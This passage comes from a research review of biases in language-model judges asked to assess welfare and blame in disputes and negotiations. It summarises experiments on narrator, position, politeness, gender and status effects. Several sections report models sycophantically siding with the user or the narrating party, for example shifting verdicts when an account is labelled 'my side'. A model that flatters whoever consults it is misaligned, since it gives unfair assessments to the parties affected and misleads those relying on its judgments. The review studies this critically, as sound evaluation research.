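Averaging over raters can also make a judge look better than it is. Suppose any two people's ratings have a correlation of 0.3. If we compare one more person with the average of *k* others, the expected correlation is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A judge exactly as good as one ordinary person would score 0.51 (1.2/2.35) against the average of 16 raters. It would therefore seem to do better than people, who score 0.3 against each other.

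In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the researchers compared a judge's scores with the average of 16 experts' scores, and compared the experts with each other in pairs. The judge correlated more strongly with the average than the experts did with each other, and the researchers concluded that it followed expert opinion more consistently than one expert follows another. But a judge no better than a single expert would probably have produced the same pattern. The correlation also didn't reflect a difference in strictness. On one dimension it was 0.70, even though the judge gave an average score of 3.50 out of 5 and the experts gave 4.59.

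*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows this problem in real ratings of answers to questions about culture. The model judges seemed to rate answer quality better than people did when the judges were compared with the average of three people, but people were compared only with each other. When both were compared in the same way, the judges' agreement with people was 0.418 and people's agreement with each other was 0.474. On two sets of more subjective criteria, the judges reached only 58% and 66% of the human level.

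Judges sometimes match people in a fair comparison. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), five people and OpenAI's o4-mini looked for inconsistent and uncooperative behaviour in 36 conversations. The researchers left out one annotator at a time to measure both the judge's agreement and the people's. The judge's average correlations were 0.55 for consistency and 0.59 for cooperation, about as high as those among the people. Both behaviours are visible in a transcript, so the result may not extend to how satisfied a party was or what a deal was worth to them.

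### When people and models make the same mistake

A fair comparison still can't reveal an error that people and judges share, such as taking camper A's thanks as a sign that A did better. A shared bias can even raise agreement while lowering accuracy, so a researcher who saw only the agreement would think the judge had improved. Suppose true welfare has a variance of 1 across parties, and the judge and a rater each add independent noise, also with a variance of 1. Their scores have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and 0.71 with the truth. If both also respond to politeness in the same way, adding a shared error with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to welfare, their correlation with each other rises to 0.67, but each one's correlation with the truth falls to 0.58.

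There is good reason to expect such shared errors, because developers train models on human writing and often on human ratings, and because people and judges respond to some of the same surface features. Contreras found that people's ratings of a chatbot's verbosity had a correlation of 0.44 with its word count, and the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.87. Length is a reasonable clue to verbosity but would be a poor clue to welfare. If people and judges both assumed that the party who argued at greater length had done better, they would agree more often but judge less accurately.

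Adding more outside raters would not expose this kind of error. To find it, researchers need either known payoffs or pairs of transcripts that describe the same deal but differ in one feature, such as politeness.

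## Experiments that change who speaks and how politely

Researchers test directly for bias by keeping the events in a transcript the same, changing one feature of how they are told, such as the narrator or the tone, and counting how many judgments change. Any change beyond the usual variation between runs must come from that feature. A *narrator effect* is a change in judgment caused only by telling the account from another person's point of view. Researchers can detect this effect without knowing the actual payoffs, but the test can't show which judgment is right.

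In most of these experiments, the judge decides who was to blame. The results show whether changing who speaks or how politely can sway a judge, but not whether it would change the judge's welfare scores.

### The same dilemma from a different viewpoint

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports the largest such experiment. It used 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers say who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two changed the viewpoint. One of these kept the first person but dropped the forum's slang, and the other retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person". The other six rewrites added cues such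 as guilt or self-justification.

Four other models judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. The table shows how often their verdicts changed.

| Model | Three unchanged runs disagreed | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
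| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Surface edits changed about as many verdicts as chance would. Viewpoint edits changed far more (24.3%), but who tells the story probably explains only part of that. The first-person rewrite changed 21.3% of verdicts even though the same person was still speaking, and the third-person rewrite changed 27.3%. The wording of the verdict labels also differed between versions, and changes to the instructions matter a great deal. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the dilemmas alone but asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. The effect of the narrator may therefore be closer to the 6-point gap between the two rewrites than to 24.3%.

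### The narrator does not always gain

Of the 5,640 verdicts that changed with the viewpoint, 1,852 went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. The rest didn't change whether the narrator was blamed, as when a verdict went from blaming only the narrator to blaming everyone. Narrators therefore did slightly better in their original posts, by a net 598 verdicts, or about 2.6% of all the viewpoint comparisons.

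The models' verdicts also moved in different directions. Across all the edits, GPT-4.1 moved from blaming no one towards blaming the other person, and both verdicts clear the narrator. DeepSeek V3 moved towards blaming everyone, including the narrator. When GPT-4.1 changed its verdict, it changed whether it blamed the narrator 28% of the time, compared with 78% for Qwen.

Having narrators defend themselves increased the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points across all the dilemmas. In one post, a man's girlfriend asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he questioned her choice because caffeine makes her anxious. The post ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. After the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three blamed him.

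The models blamed narrators least often when they were not asked for a verdict. In a smaller sample, they blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases under the usual instructions, but in 9.2% when given just the story. Given just the story, they often replied with sympathy and practical advice instead of a verdict, so another model had to determine whom, if anyone, each reply blamed.

### Newer models

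All four of those models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer test is *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026). It took posts whose top-ranked comment blamed the narrator, from the same forum, and gave each model a first-person and a third-person version of each post. A pair scored 1 if the model blamed the narrator more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed the narrator less, and 0.5 if there was no difference. An average above 0.5 means that telling the story in the first person helps the narrator.

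GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so first-person narrators gained nothing overall. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, averaged 0.56, which means the share of pairs in which the first-person version helped the narrator was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it hurt.

An average of 0.5 can also result from many changes in opposite directions that cancel out. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, nearly a quarter of the verdicts changed, but the net shift was 2.6 points, which would score only about 0.51 on this scale. The newer models may be steadier, but we can't tell from the average.

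The instructions can also bring the advantage back. When Isley and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to respond more receptively, by engaging thoughtfully with the user's view, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. A developer who asks a judge to be warm towards its user could therefore make it more lenient towards that user.

### A very small study of ambiguous situations

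*What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used 24 short prompts about what another person meant in an ambiguous situation, such as when a supervisor has turned cold. Half were in the first person, and half described a comparable situation in the third person. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once in March 2025, for a total of 72 responses.

The researchers looked for *alignment*, where a model turns the narrator's tentative suspicion into a confident account. In the teacher–student cases, they found it in 4 of 9 first-person responses and 0 of 9 third-person responses. Each group of nine came from three models answering three prompts. If the viewpoint made no difference and the responses were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. This was also the largest contrast among four kinds of relationship.

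Overall, 13 of 36 first-person responses and 7 of 36 third-person responses showed alignment. The entire difference comes from the teacher–student and friendship cases. In the romantic and workplace cases combined, 6 of 18 first-person responses and 7 of 18 third-person responses showed alignment. One researcher coded all the responses, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The difference is worth testing with more cases, but this study can't establish how large the effect is or whether it depends on the kind of relationship.

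### Both sides of the same dispute

A third-person rewrite still contains only what the narrator chose to include, so an insult the narrator left out will be missing from the rewrite too. Researchers also need the other side's account to find out how much a judge depends on the narrator's.

Early research used one-sided accounts. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that eight models cleared the narrator in 42% of posts where the forum had blamed them. The models may have favoured whoever was speaking, or they may have been more lenient than the forum.

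Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 pairs of posts that tell the same conflict from opposite sides. A model had to say whether each narrator was at fault, and the researchers counted how often it cleared both narrators. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 43% of pairs on its public website, but in 82.3% through its API. Testing a judge through one of these routes may therefore give a poor estimate of how it behaves through the other.

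A deliberately sycophantic persona in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 conflicts (63%). DeepSeek's rate through the developer interface was higher, but the two studies used different sets of conflicts.

A model can clear both sides without being inconsistent. The models in Klem and Peters's test could give only two answers, so a model that thought no one was at fault would have to clear both narrators. The paired posts can also differ in more than their narrator. In one pair, a 15-year-old complains that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. The mother's version describes the outing as a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A judge might reasonably be more sympathetic to an exhausted parent, even if the extra detail appears only in her account.

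Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by giving the model both accounts every time. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes, inheritances and child custody, with a paragraph from each party. Only the order of the paragraphs and their labels changed, with one account labelled "my side" and the other "their side". The model then had to choose "You" or "Them".

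Christian and Mazor measured a model's preference in logits, the logarithm of the odds that it picks a given side. Moving the "my side" label from one party to the other shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.34 logits on average. For a model with no view on the merits, a shift that size would change its chance of siding with a party from about 1% to about 99%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shifted by 16.10 logits on average.

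Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so in most, but leaned against the user in a minority. So a party who consults a judge can't count on its support, and we can't predict from the average bias how the judge will treat a particular dispute.

Giving these two models both accounts did not make them neutral when one party was the user. A judge that reads a transcript for a mediator has no such user to favour. But the same problem could arise if one party's agent runs the judge, or if the prompt presents the task from one player's side, as Kwon and colleagues' campsite prompts did.

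### Adding a defendant's statement

Another way to change who speaks is to let one party address the judge directly. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. Each case had two versions of the defendant and twelve jurors with different political views. The jurors decided every case once without a statement from the defendant and once with a statement about 15 sentences long, which might explain the act, express remorse or appeal for sympathy.

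Wu scored each verdict from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious charge. Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. The table shows six of the 20 models.

| Model | Unchanged | Softened | Hardened | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.7% | 15.0% | 5.3% | −0.55 |
| Grok-4.3 | 69.1% | 18.7% | 12.2% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.5% | 7.4% | 7.0% | +0.05 |
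| GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 8.8% | 9.0% | +0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.5% | 7.9% | 13.7% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 69.9% | 11.2% | 18.9% | +0.59 |

For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts softened slightly more often than they hardened, but their average severity rose because the increases were larger. Some changes in every row may be due to chance, since a model can give different verdicts in the same case, but chance alone would not produce the lopsided results for Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen3.

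Emotion and remorse also had mixed effects. A lawyer rated how emotionally powerful and how remorseful each statement was. More emotional statements led to milder verdicts in a modest majority of models, but to harsher ones in some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse helped the defendant with some models and made no clear difference with half of all models. It hurt the defendant with Grok and a few GPT models, whose jurors often treated an apology as an admission. For most models, a match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics mattered more than emotion or remorse.

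These statements added facts and excuses as well as emotion. A defendant who mentions earlier threats gives the jurors a reason to consider self-defence, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error. The experiment shows that speaking can help or hurt a party, but it can't separate the effects of what the defendant said and how they said it.

### From blame to welfare

A judge that believes one party's complaint too readily could both favour that party on blame and underestimate their welfare. Suppose camper B complains that A took all the food and left B's family to manage somehow. The judge might believe B, blame A for being greedy, and conclude that B ended up worse off, even though B has 23 points and A has 19.

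Underestimating B's welfare could then help B, because a mediator who tries to raise the lowest score would look for a deal that gives B more. So even if a study shows that narrators escape blame, we can't tell whether a judge would overrate or underrate their welfare, or whether they would gain from the mistake.

In the juror experiment, the verdict changes the defendant's welfare instead of measuring it, because a conviction makes the defendant worse off. A juror could correctly predict that prison would ruin someone's life and still vote to convict. To test a welfare judge, researchers would have to keep the sentence fixed and ask how well off the defendant is afterward.

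### Politeness with the content held fixed

Politeness is hard to study because polite people may also make different offers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, separated tone from content using Werewolf, a game where players with hidden roles discuss whom to trust and vote to eliminate one another. They saved 30 games between AI agents at the start of each in-game day, then replayed each day with one player's remarks rewritten to be blunter or friendlier. For example, "you should vote to execute P2 today" became "let's stick together on this one and vote to execute P2 today". The other players rated one another's reliability from 1 to 10 and voted.

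Politeness had no clear effect. Even when the tone was not rewritten, reliability ratings changed by an average of 0.62 points between replays, and 16% of votes changed. Rewriting the tone added at most 0.01 points to the average rating change and had no detectable effect on votes.

However, the main measure of trust counted the size of each change and ignored its direction, so random changes could hide a small, consistent shift. When Li and colleagues looked at direction, they found that village players rated a consistently friendly speaker 0.08 points lower. The researchers ran several tests and did not correct this one for multiple comparisons, so the result may be due to chance, and the effect is tiny even if it is real.

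The experiment also left out the forms of politeness most likely to mislead a welfare judge. Li and colleagues excluded hedged requests, because hedging makes a speaker sound less committed, and indirect hints, because the rewrites lost most of the original meaning. The traveller who needs a ground-floor room but says she "would prefer" one is making a hedged request. All the players used the same DeepSeek model and were deciding whom to trust in a game of deception, not who had gained from a deal.

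Some research on politeness studies how people address the judge, not how the parties address each other. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models to rate how relevant passages were to a search, using instructions that ranged from rude to extremely deferential. The changes were small for most models, and where tone did matter, it mainly made the judge stricter or more lenient overall. A uniform shift like this would affect a comparison between two parties less than if the judge responded to one party's tone.

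### An experiment on tone and welfare

We found no experiment that changes one party's tone, keeps that party's payoff fixed and has a judge rate how well off each party is. Such an experiment is worth running because language models can detect tone, which may also affect their other scores. In earlier work, GPT-4o's ratings of whether a chatbot sounded respectful matched people's ratings fairly well. If tone does affect the other scores, an agent trained on them could learn to sound pleasant instead of learning to bargain better.

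The campsite game would suit such a test. Researchers could take finished negotiations and rewrite only A's messages, once warmly and once curtly, leaving every offer, stated need and final division the same. People who didn't know the purpose would check that the meaning had survived. A judge would then estimate both campers' payoffs from each version. The effect of tone on A's score is

*ŵ*_A(warm) − *ŵ*_A(curt)

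A's true payoff is the same in both versions, so it cancels out of the difference. The researchers would calculate the same difference for B, since A's warmth might also make B seem better off. They would then repeat the test with B's messages rewritten instead. Scoring unchanged transcripts several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

The test doesn't need to be large. If the judge's estimates typically vary by 3 points from run to run, about 280 negotiations would be enough to estimate the average effect to within half a point, with 95% confidence.

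As in the test for hidden values, the judge should score each transcript with and without the campers' values. Any effect of tone is an error when the judge has those values, but when it doesn't, a warm reply may be evidence that A liked the deal. Tone may also be useful evidence if the judge is predicting self-reports, because people who express anger in a dispute tend to be less satisfied afterwards. In that case, the researchers would need to compare the judge's response to tone with how the parties felt.

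### Parties who say little or nothing

Even a judge with no bias against quiet people has less evidence about a party who says little. In the earlier campsite example, B's items could be worth from 17 to 23 points if B never says which ones matter. A judge that considers all six orders of B's priorities equally likely would estimate the average, 20 points. B's true payoff is 23, so the judge underestimates it by 3. If the true payoff were 17, the judge would overestimate it by 3 and wrongly place B ahead of A, who has 19.

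A sensible judge's estimate for a silent party will generally tend towards the average, so the judge will underrate silent parties who did well and overrate those who did badly. This could do harm if the people with the most to lose are also the least able to speak up, because their losses would look ordinary.

How long each party speaks could create a separate bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a known tendency of judges to favour longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate, and notes that emotional tone can also sway them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for such biases by changing one irrelevant feature of an answer, such as its length, but keeping its quality the same. These judges were choosing the better of two texts, though. A judge of welfare might instead take a long complaint as a sign that someone had done badly.

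Very small changes in length seem to have little effect, at least on judgments of blame. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence changed 8.1% of verdicts and removing one changed 7.9%, about as many as would change by chance. These edits changed a single narrator's story by only one sentence, so we can't tell from them what happens when one party in a negotiation writes five times as much as the other. Researchers could test this by padding one camper's messages with remarks about the weather and checking whether either camper's score changes.

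In the forum experiments, the other person in the conflict never speaks unless the researchers supply their side. A sycophantic model may give that person even less attention. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one in conversations about personal conflicts. The sycophantic model's responses mentioned the other person less often and were much less likely to encourage the user to consider that person's perspective. The study didn't test the accuracy of welfare scores, but a judge that barely considers someone is unlikely to assess their welfare well.

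A language model judge assessing a child's welfare after a custody dispute may have only the parents' accounts. Researchers could keep the child's circumstances, the final arrangement and the description of the child's needs the same, and change only which parent gives the description. Any consistent change in the child's welfare score would then show that the choice of narrator can affect the score of someone who never spoke.

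## Experiments that change the order, number or identity of the parties

Listing camper B before camper A, or telling the judge that B is called Maria instead of Mark, doesn't make either camper better or worse off, so a fair judge's scores should stay the same. If we add campers, the judge should consider their interests too, but still assess the original two as accurately as before. Researchers have mostly tested such changes on verdicts, preferences and summaries. A few studies come closer to testing judgments of welfare, because the model had to estimate someone's distress, pain or satisfaction with life.

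### Reversing the parties in a legal case

A *position effect* is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the parties or texts appear. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) looked for position effects in 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so no answer was clearly right. AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides. Each of 20 AI judges then read the facts and one argument per side, and chose a winner. Some of the 20 were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning.

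The researchers then repeated the trials in which GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o had argued against each other, with the parties and arguments in reverse order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge.

The winner can change because the judge steadily prefers one position, or because its answers are unstable and might have changed anyway. Two of the published figures are enough to separate these explanations: *F*, the share of trials in which the winner changed, and *P*, the share of all verdicts that went to the party listed first. When the same party wins in both orders, it wins once from each position, so those trials always split evenly between the positions. Any imbalance must come from the trials in which the winner changed. The share of trials in which the first position won both times is therefore

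(*F* + 2*P* − 1) / 2

and the share in which the second position won both times is (*F* − 2*P* + 1) / 2. The published percentages imply 116 trials per judge, which gives these counts for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Winner changed | First position won both times | Second position won both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 67 (58%) | 35 | 32 |
| Magistral Small | 44 (38%) | 11 | 33 |
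| DeepSeek Reasoner | 28 (24%) | 22 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 27 (23%) | 3 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 21 (18%) | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 20 (17%) | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 (11%) | 8 | 5 |

GPT-5-nano changed its answer most often but had almost no preference for either position. It did no better than a judge that picked at random each time, which would change the winner in half the trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer less than half as often, but nearly always in favour of the party listed second, so someone who knew this could gain an advantage by choosing the order.

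Suttle and Lillis report a statistically significant preference for one position in eight of the 20 judges, but their table supports only seven, since the eighth, a Gemini model, has a p-value of 0.743. Their test can also miss real preferences, because it includes trials that by definition split evenly between the two positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), yet 18 of its 21 changed trials favoured the second position. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time.

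Some of the changes would have happened without any reversal. When the judges saw no arguments, they gave their most common answer to a case between 71% and 97% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order had a much larger effect than this background instability for almost every judge. But the reversal test compares two runs, and either can depart from the usual answer. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with *p* = 0.97, that is about 6%, well below the 18% observed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with *p* = 0.92, it could be as high as 15%, so chance alone might explain all of its changes. A better baseline would come from repeating the same prompt, including the arguments, in the same order.

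The verdicts also depended on who argued the case. Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so a judge that considered only the merits would have sided with each about half the time. In the most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5-nano was at the low end because it was bad at telling which of two arguments was better, not because it was hard to persuade. When it read only an argument against its earlier answer, it switched sides in 82% of trials.

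### Position effects when judges compare two texts

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured instability by asking the same question 50 times. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three questions in ten, but on eight of the 29, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority.

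Response A won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%) with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 (59%) with GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan treats the 72% as a preference for whichever response came first. The result is hard to interpret because the paper describes A as the response shown first but also describes the order as random on each trial. If A was always the same response, it may have won because it was better. If A was whichever response came first, the judges must have chosen the first response all 50 times on many questions, which is a far stronger bias than the paper describes.

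When the same judges scored each response separately, the average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. But the judges usually picked a winner when they compared the two. Similarly, if both campers end up with 21 points, a judge that has to say who did better may name one of them, even though it would give them nearly equal scores separately.

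The way software extracts a verdict can make a position effect look larger than it is. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To save time, some evaluation software records whichever of "X" or "Y" is the more probable first token as the verdict, without letting the judge write an answer. But the judge might have been about to write "Let's compare the two responses" instead of either letter.

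*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared this shortcut with verdicts taken from full written answers. For 924 pairs of responses, the judge would not have started its answer with a verdict. Swapping the order of the responses changed the shortcut's verdict in 89.7% of these pairs and the written verdict in 47.5%. In 827 of the 829 pairs where the shortcut's verdict changed, it chose the first position both times.

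The shortcut changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten tests. The judges were close to guessing on the 924 pairs, so always choosing the first position was about as accurate as their written verdicts. A developer could therefore check a judge's accuracy, find nothing wrong, and still publish an inflated position effect. All 924 pairs came from Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading models. The problem also depends on details of the prompt. When the researchers renamed the responses from X and Y to 1 and 2, one judge started with a verdict on 68% of pairs, up from 51%.

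### Order in a transcript

None of these experiments involved welfare scores. To test whether position affects those scores, researchers could reverse the order in which the prompt introduces the parties, lists their values and asks for their scores. They couldn't simply reverse the negotiation itself, because a later offer replaces an earlier one.

Suppose a judge adds 5 points to whichever camper the prompt lists first. In Deal 1, A truly has 19 points and B has 23. With A listed first, the judge would report 24 for A and 23 for B, wrongly putting A ahead. With B listed first, it would report 19 for A and 28 for B. A's score changes by 5 points even though the deal is the same. No published study appears to have run this test, so we don't know how large the effect is for current judges.

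Speaking order may also matter when a transcript has many speakers. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured how fully and accurately models' summaries of debates covered each speaker. Every model except GPT-5 covered people who spoke early or late better than those in the middle. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, two small open models, left out many of the middle speakers. The bias shrank when the prompt told the models to give every speaker equal attention.

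Shorter, independent contributions may not cause the same problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the order of up to 300 written opinions did not meaningfully affect the quality of models' summaries. Both studies measured how well a summary represents people. A judge that missed a middle speaker's objection would probably misjudge that speaker's welfare too, but neither study tested this.

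### Several parties against one

When several parties want the same thing, a judge could give their shared interest too much weight. Suppose four flatmates agree to start quiet hours later. Three of them gain 2 points each, and the fourth, who works early shifts, loses 7, so the total falls by 1 point. If the judge hears three people welcome the change and one complain, it might put the loss at only 3.5. The total would then appear to rise by 2.5 points, and a mediator who relied on it would approve the change.

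The sum rightly gives three people's gains more weight than one person's gain of the same size. The judge's mistake was to underestimate one person's loss because fewer people mentioned it. To test for this mistake, researchers could keep everyone's gains and losses fixed and change only whether the three flatmates each speak or send one spokesperson. The fourth flatmate's score should not change. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for welfare scores.

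A majority among the parties is also different from a majority among evaluators. Telling a judge that three flatmates like the change gives it information about their welfare, while telling it that most other evaluators approved the outcome gives it only their opinion and may lead it to conform.

The closest evidence on minorities comes from summaries of public opinion. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* uses 1,000 opinions on US tariff policy and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Models summarised all the opinions on each topic, and a separate model rated from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each person.

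Summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of 18 summarising models differed by 0.07 in their overall ratings, which also covered qualities such as neutrality. When the researchers instead used software to find unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups does not alone explain the gaps.

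The two methods picked out largely different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. People who considered themselves in the minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly. For example, one wrote that more data was needed to know whether tariffs would help. People with unusual views, such as one who used AI to help grow a culture for brewing kombucha, often didn't realise that their views were rare. A judge of welfare could similarly overlook a hesitant party's need or fail to recognise an unusual need.

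Some of the gap may come from the scoring model, which was trained on people's ratings and agreed with them only moderately (a correlation of about 0.48). If it was also poor at recognising unusual opinions, it would have given them low scores even when the summary covered them. A short summary of 1,000 opinions must also leave many out and can reasonably give common views more space, whereas a judge that scores each party separately has no such reason to favour some parties over others.

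### Changing someone's gender

The most direct test of prejudice is to change a party's identity while keeping the events the same. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) took 11,270 two-person conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had GPT-4o write four versions of each, one for each combination of genders. GPT-5 mini and three open models then decided whether the narrator was at fault.

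Changing one person's gender changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts. Many of these changes may have been due to chance, since models sometimes gave different verdicts on the same version. But random changes would favour men and women equally often, whereas 64% to 73% of these changes favoured women. With GPT-5 mini, 3,502 changes favoured women and 1,326 favoured men, a difference equal to 4.8% of all comparisons.

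The other person's gender mattered more than the narrator's. Making the narrator a woman reduced the odds of blaming her by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied the odds of blaming the narrator by 2.7 to 9.2. These multiples sound larger than their practical effect. If a model had a 1% chance of blaming a narrator, multiplying the odds by 9.2 would raise that chance to about 8.5%.

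In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared a male narrator with a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. Changing one partner's gender also changes whether the couple is same-sex, which could affect the verdict. When the researchers excluded romantic and unclear relationships, making the other person a woman still multiplied the odds of blame by 2.1 to 4.2.

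Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that comes much closer to assessing welfare. For 15% of the posts, they asked the models to rate the other person from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including how much harm or distress that person had experienced. The models rated women's harm 0.29 to 0.47 points higher than men's in the same situation. They also rated women as more sympathetic and as having less control over what happened.

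This result shows that a party's gender can change a model's estimate of how badly that party fared. The effect is small, but it could change which of two similar outcomes a model rates as worse. The result doesn't show whether the models overestimated women's distress or underestimated men's, because nobody knew how the people had felt. The models also rated only the person who wasn't telling the story, so we can't tell whether a narrator's gender would have the same effect.

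*Harsher on Male?* (2026) found that models explained identical misconduct differently depending on whether a man or a woman had committed it. This result is about moral judgment and doesn't establish that gender changes how well off a model thinks each person is.

### Race and sex in ratings of pain

Identity doesn't always affect current models' estimates of suffering. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models read medical cases and rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10. They changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested through the patient's name. The main test ran 14 models, several at more than one setting, on 50 cases written by a clinician.

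The researchers compared each patient with a White man who had the same condition. They made 1,386 comparisons of pain ratings and treatment decisions, some of them on six further cases. None remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In 237 of the 238 comparisons of pain ratings on the clinician's cases, the data ruled out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point. Earlier researchers had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same cases and found differences in treatment between groups.

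The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the White male patient received the high dose of an opioid in 6% to 93% of responses. Two patients with different judges could therefore get very different assessments even if neither judge was prejudiced.

These results are compatible with the gender effect on harm ratings. The medical cases described symptoms and usually vital signs, whereas someone reading a post about a family argument has to infer how upset the other person was. Models may rely more on stereotypes when they have less evidence. If so, a judge would be most likely to show bias when a party's values or feelings are missing from the transcript. Each medical case also had only one patient, so the study didn't test how models compare two people with opposing interests.

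### The judge's assigned identity and the parties' status

A judge may also respond differently if its instructions give it an identity. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) used 6,050 short accounts of real events, such as a string of job rejections, from a public collection. They told a model to answer as a member of a particular group, then asked it to rate how intense the emotion of the person in the account was, from 0 to 100. They varied the race, nationality or religion of both the model's character and the person.

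Models usually predicted stronger feelings when the two belonged to the same group. In the basic test of race, the gap was about 27 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, based on the published figures. Across all the tests, the gap averaged 2.11 standard deviations for that model and 0.13 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where it sometimes reversed for religion. Although the researchers tested only four open models, all from 2024 or earlier, the result is a reason not to tell a judge to answer as someone who shares one party's background.

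A difference between a model's estimates for two groups is not always a mistake. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) found that models predicted more anger and fear for younger people and more sadness for older ones. Such predictions might be right on average and still wrong about a particular 25-year-old. Researchers would need to compare a judge's estimates with what people of each age report to tell whether the estimates are biased.

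A party's social status can change how much a piece of evidence helps that party. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), models allocated resources, assigned fault and mediated disputes between parties with different occupations, some of whom had official documents. In one dispute, a document protected the lower-status party when that party held it, but the protection disappeared or reversed when the higher-status party held the same document.

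Researchers can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount for status, say 2 points, if the size and direction of the bias depend on who holds the evidence. The experiment measured allocations and fault, though, so we don't know whether welfare scores would show the same pattern.

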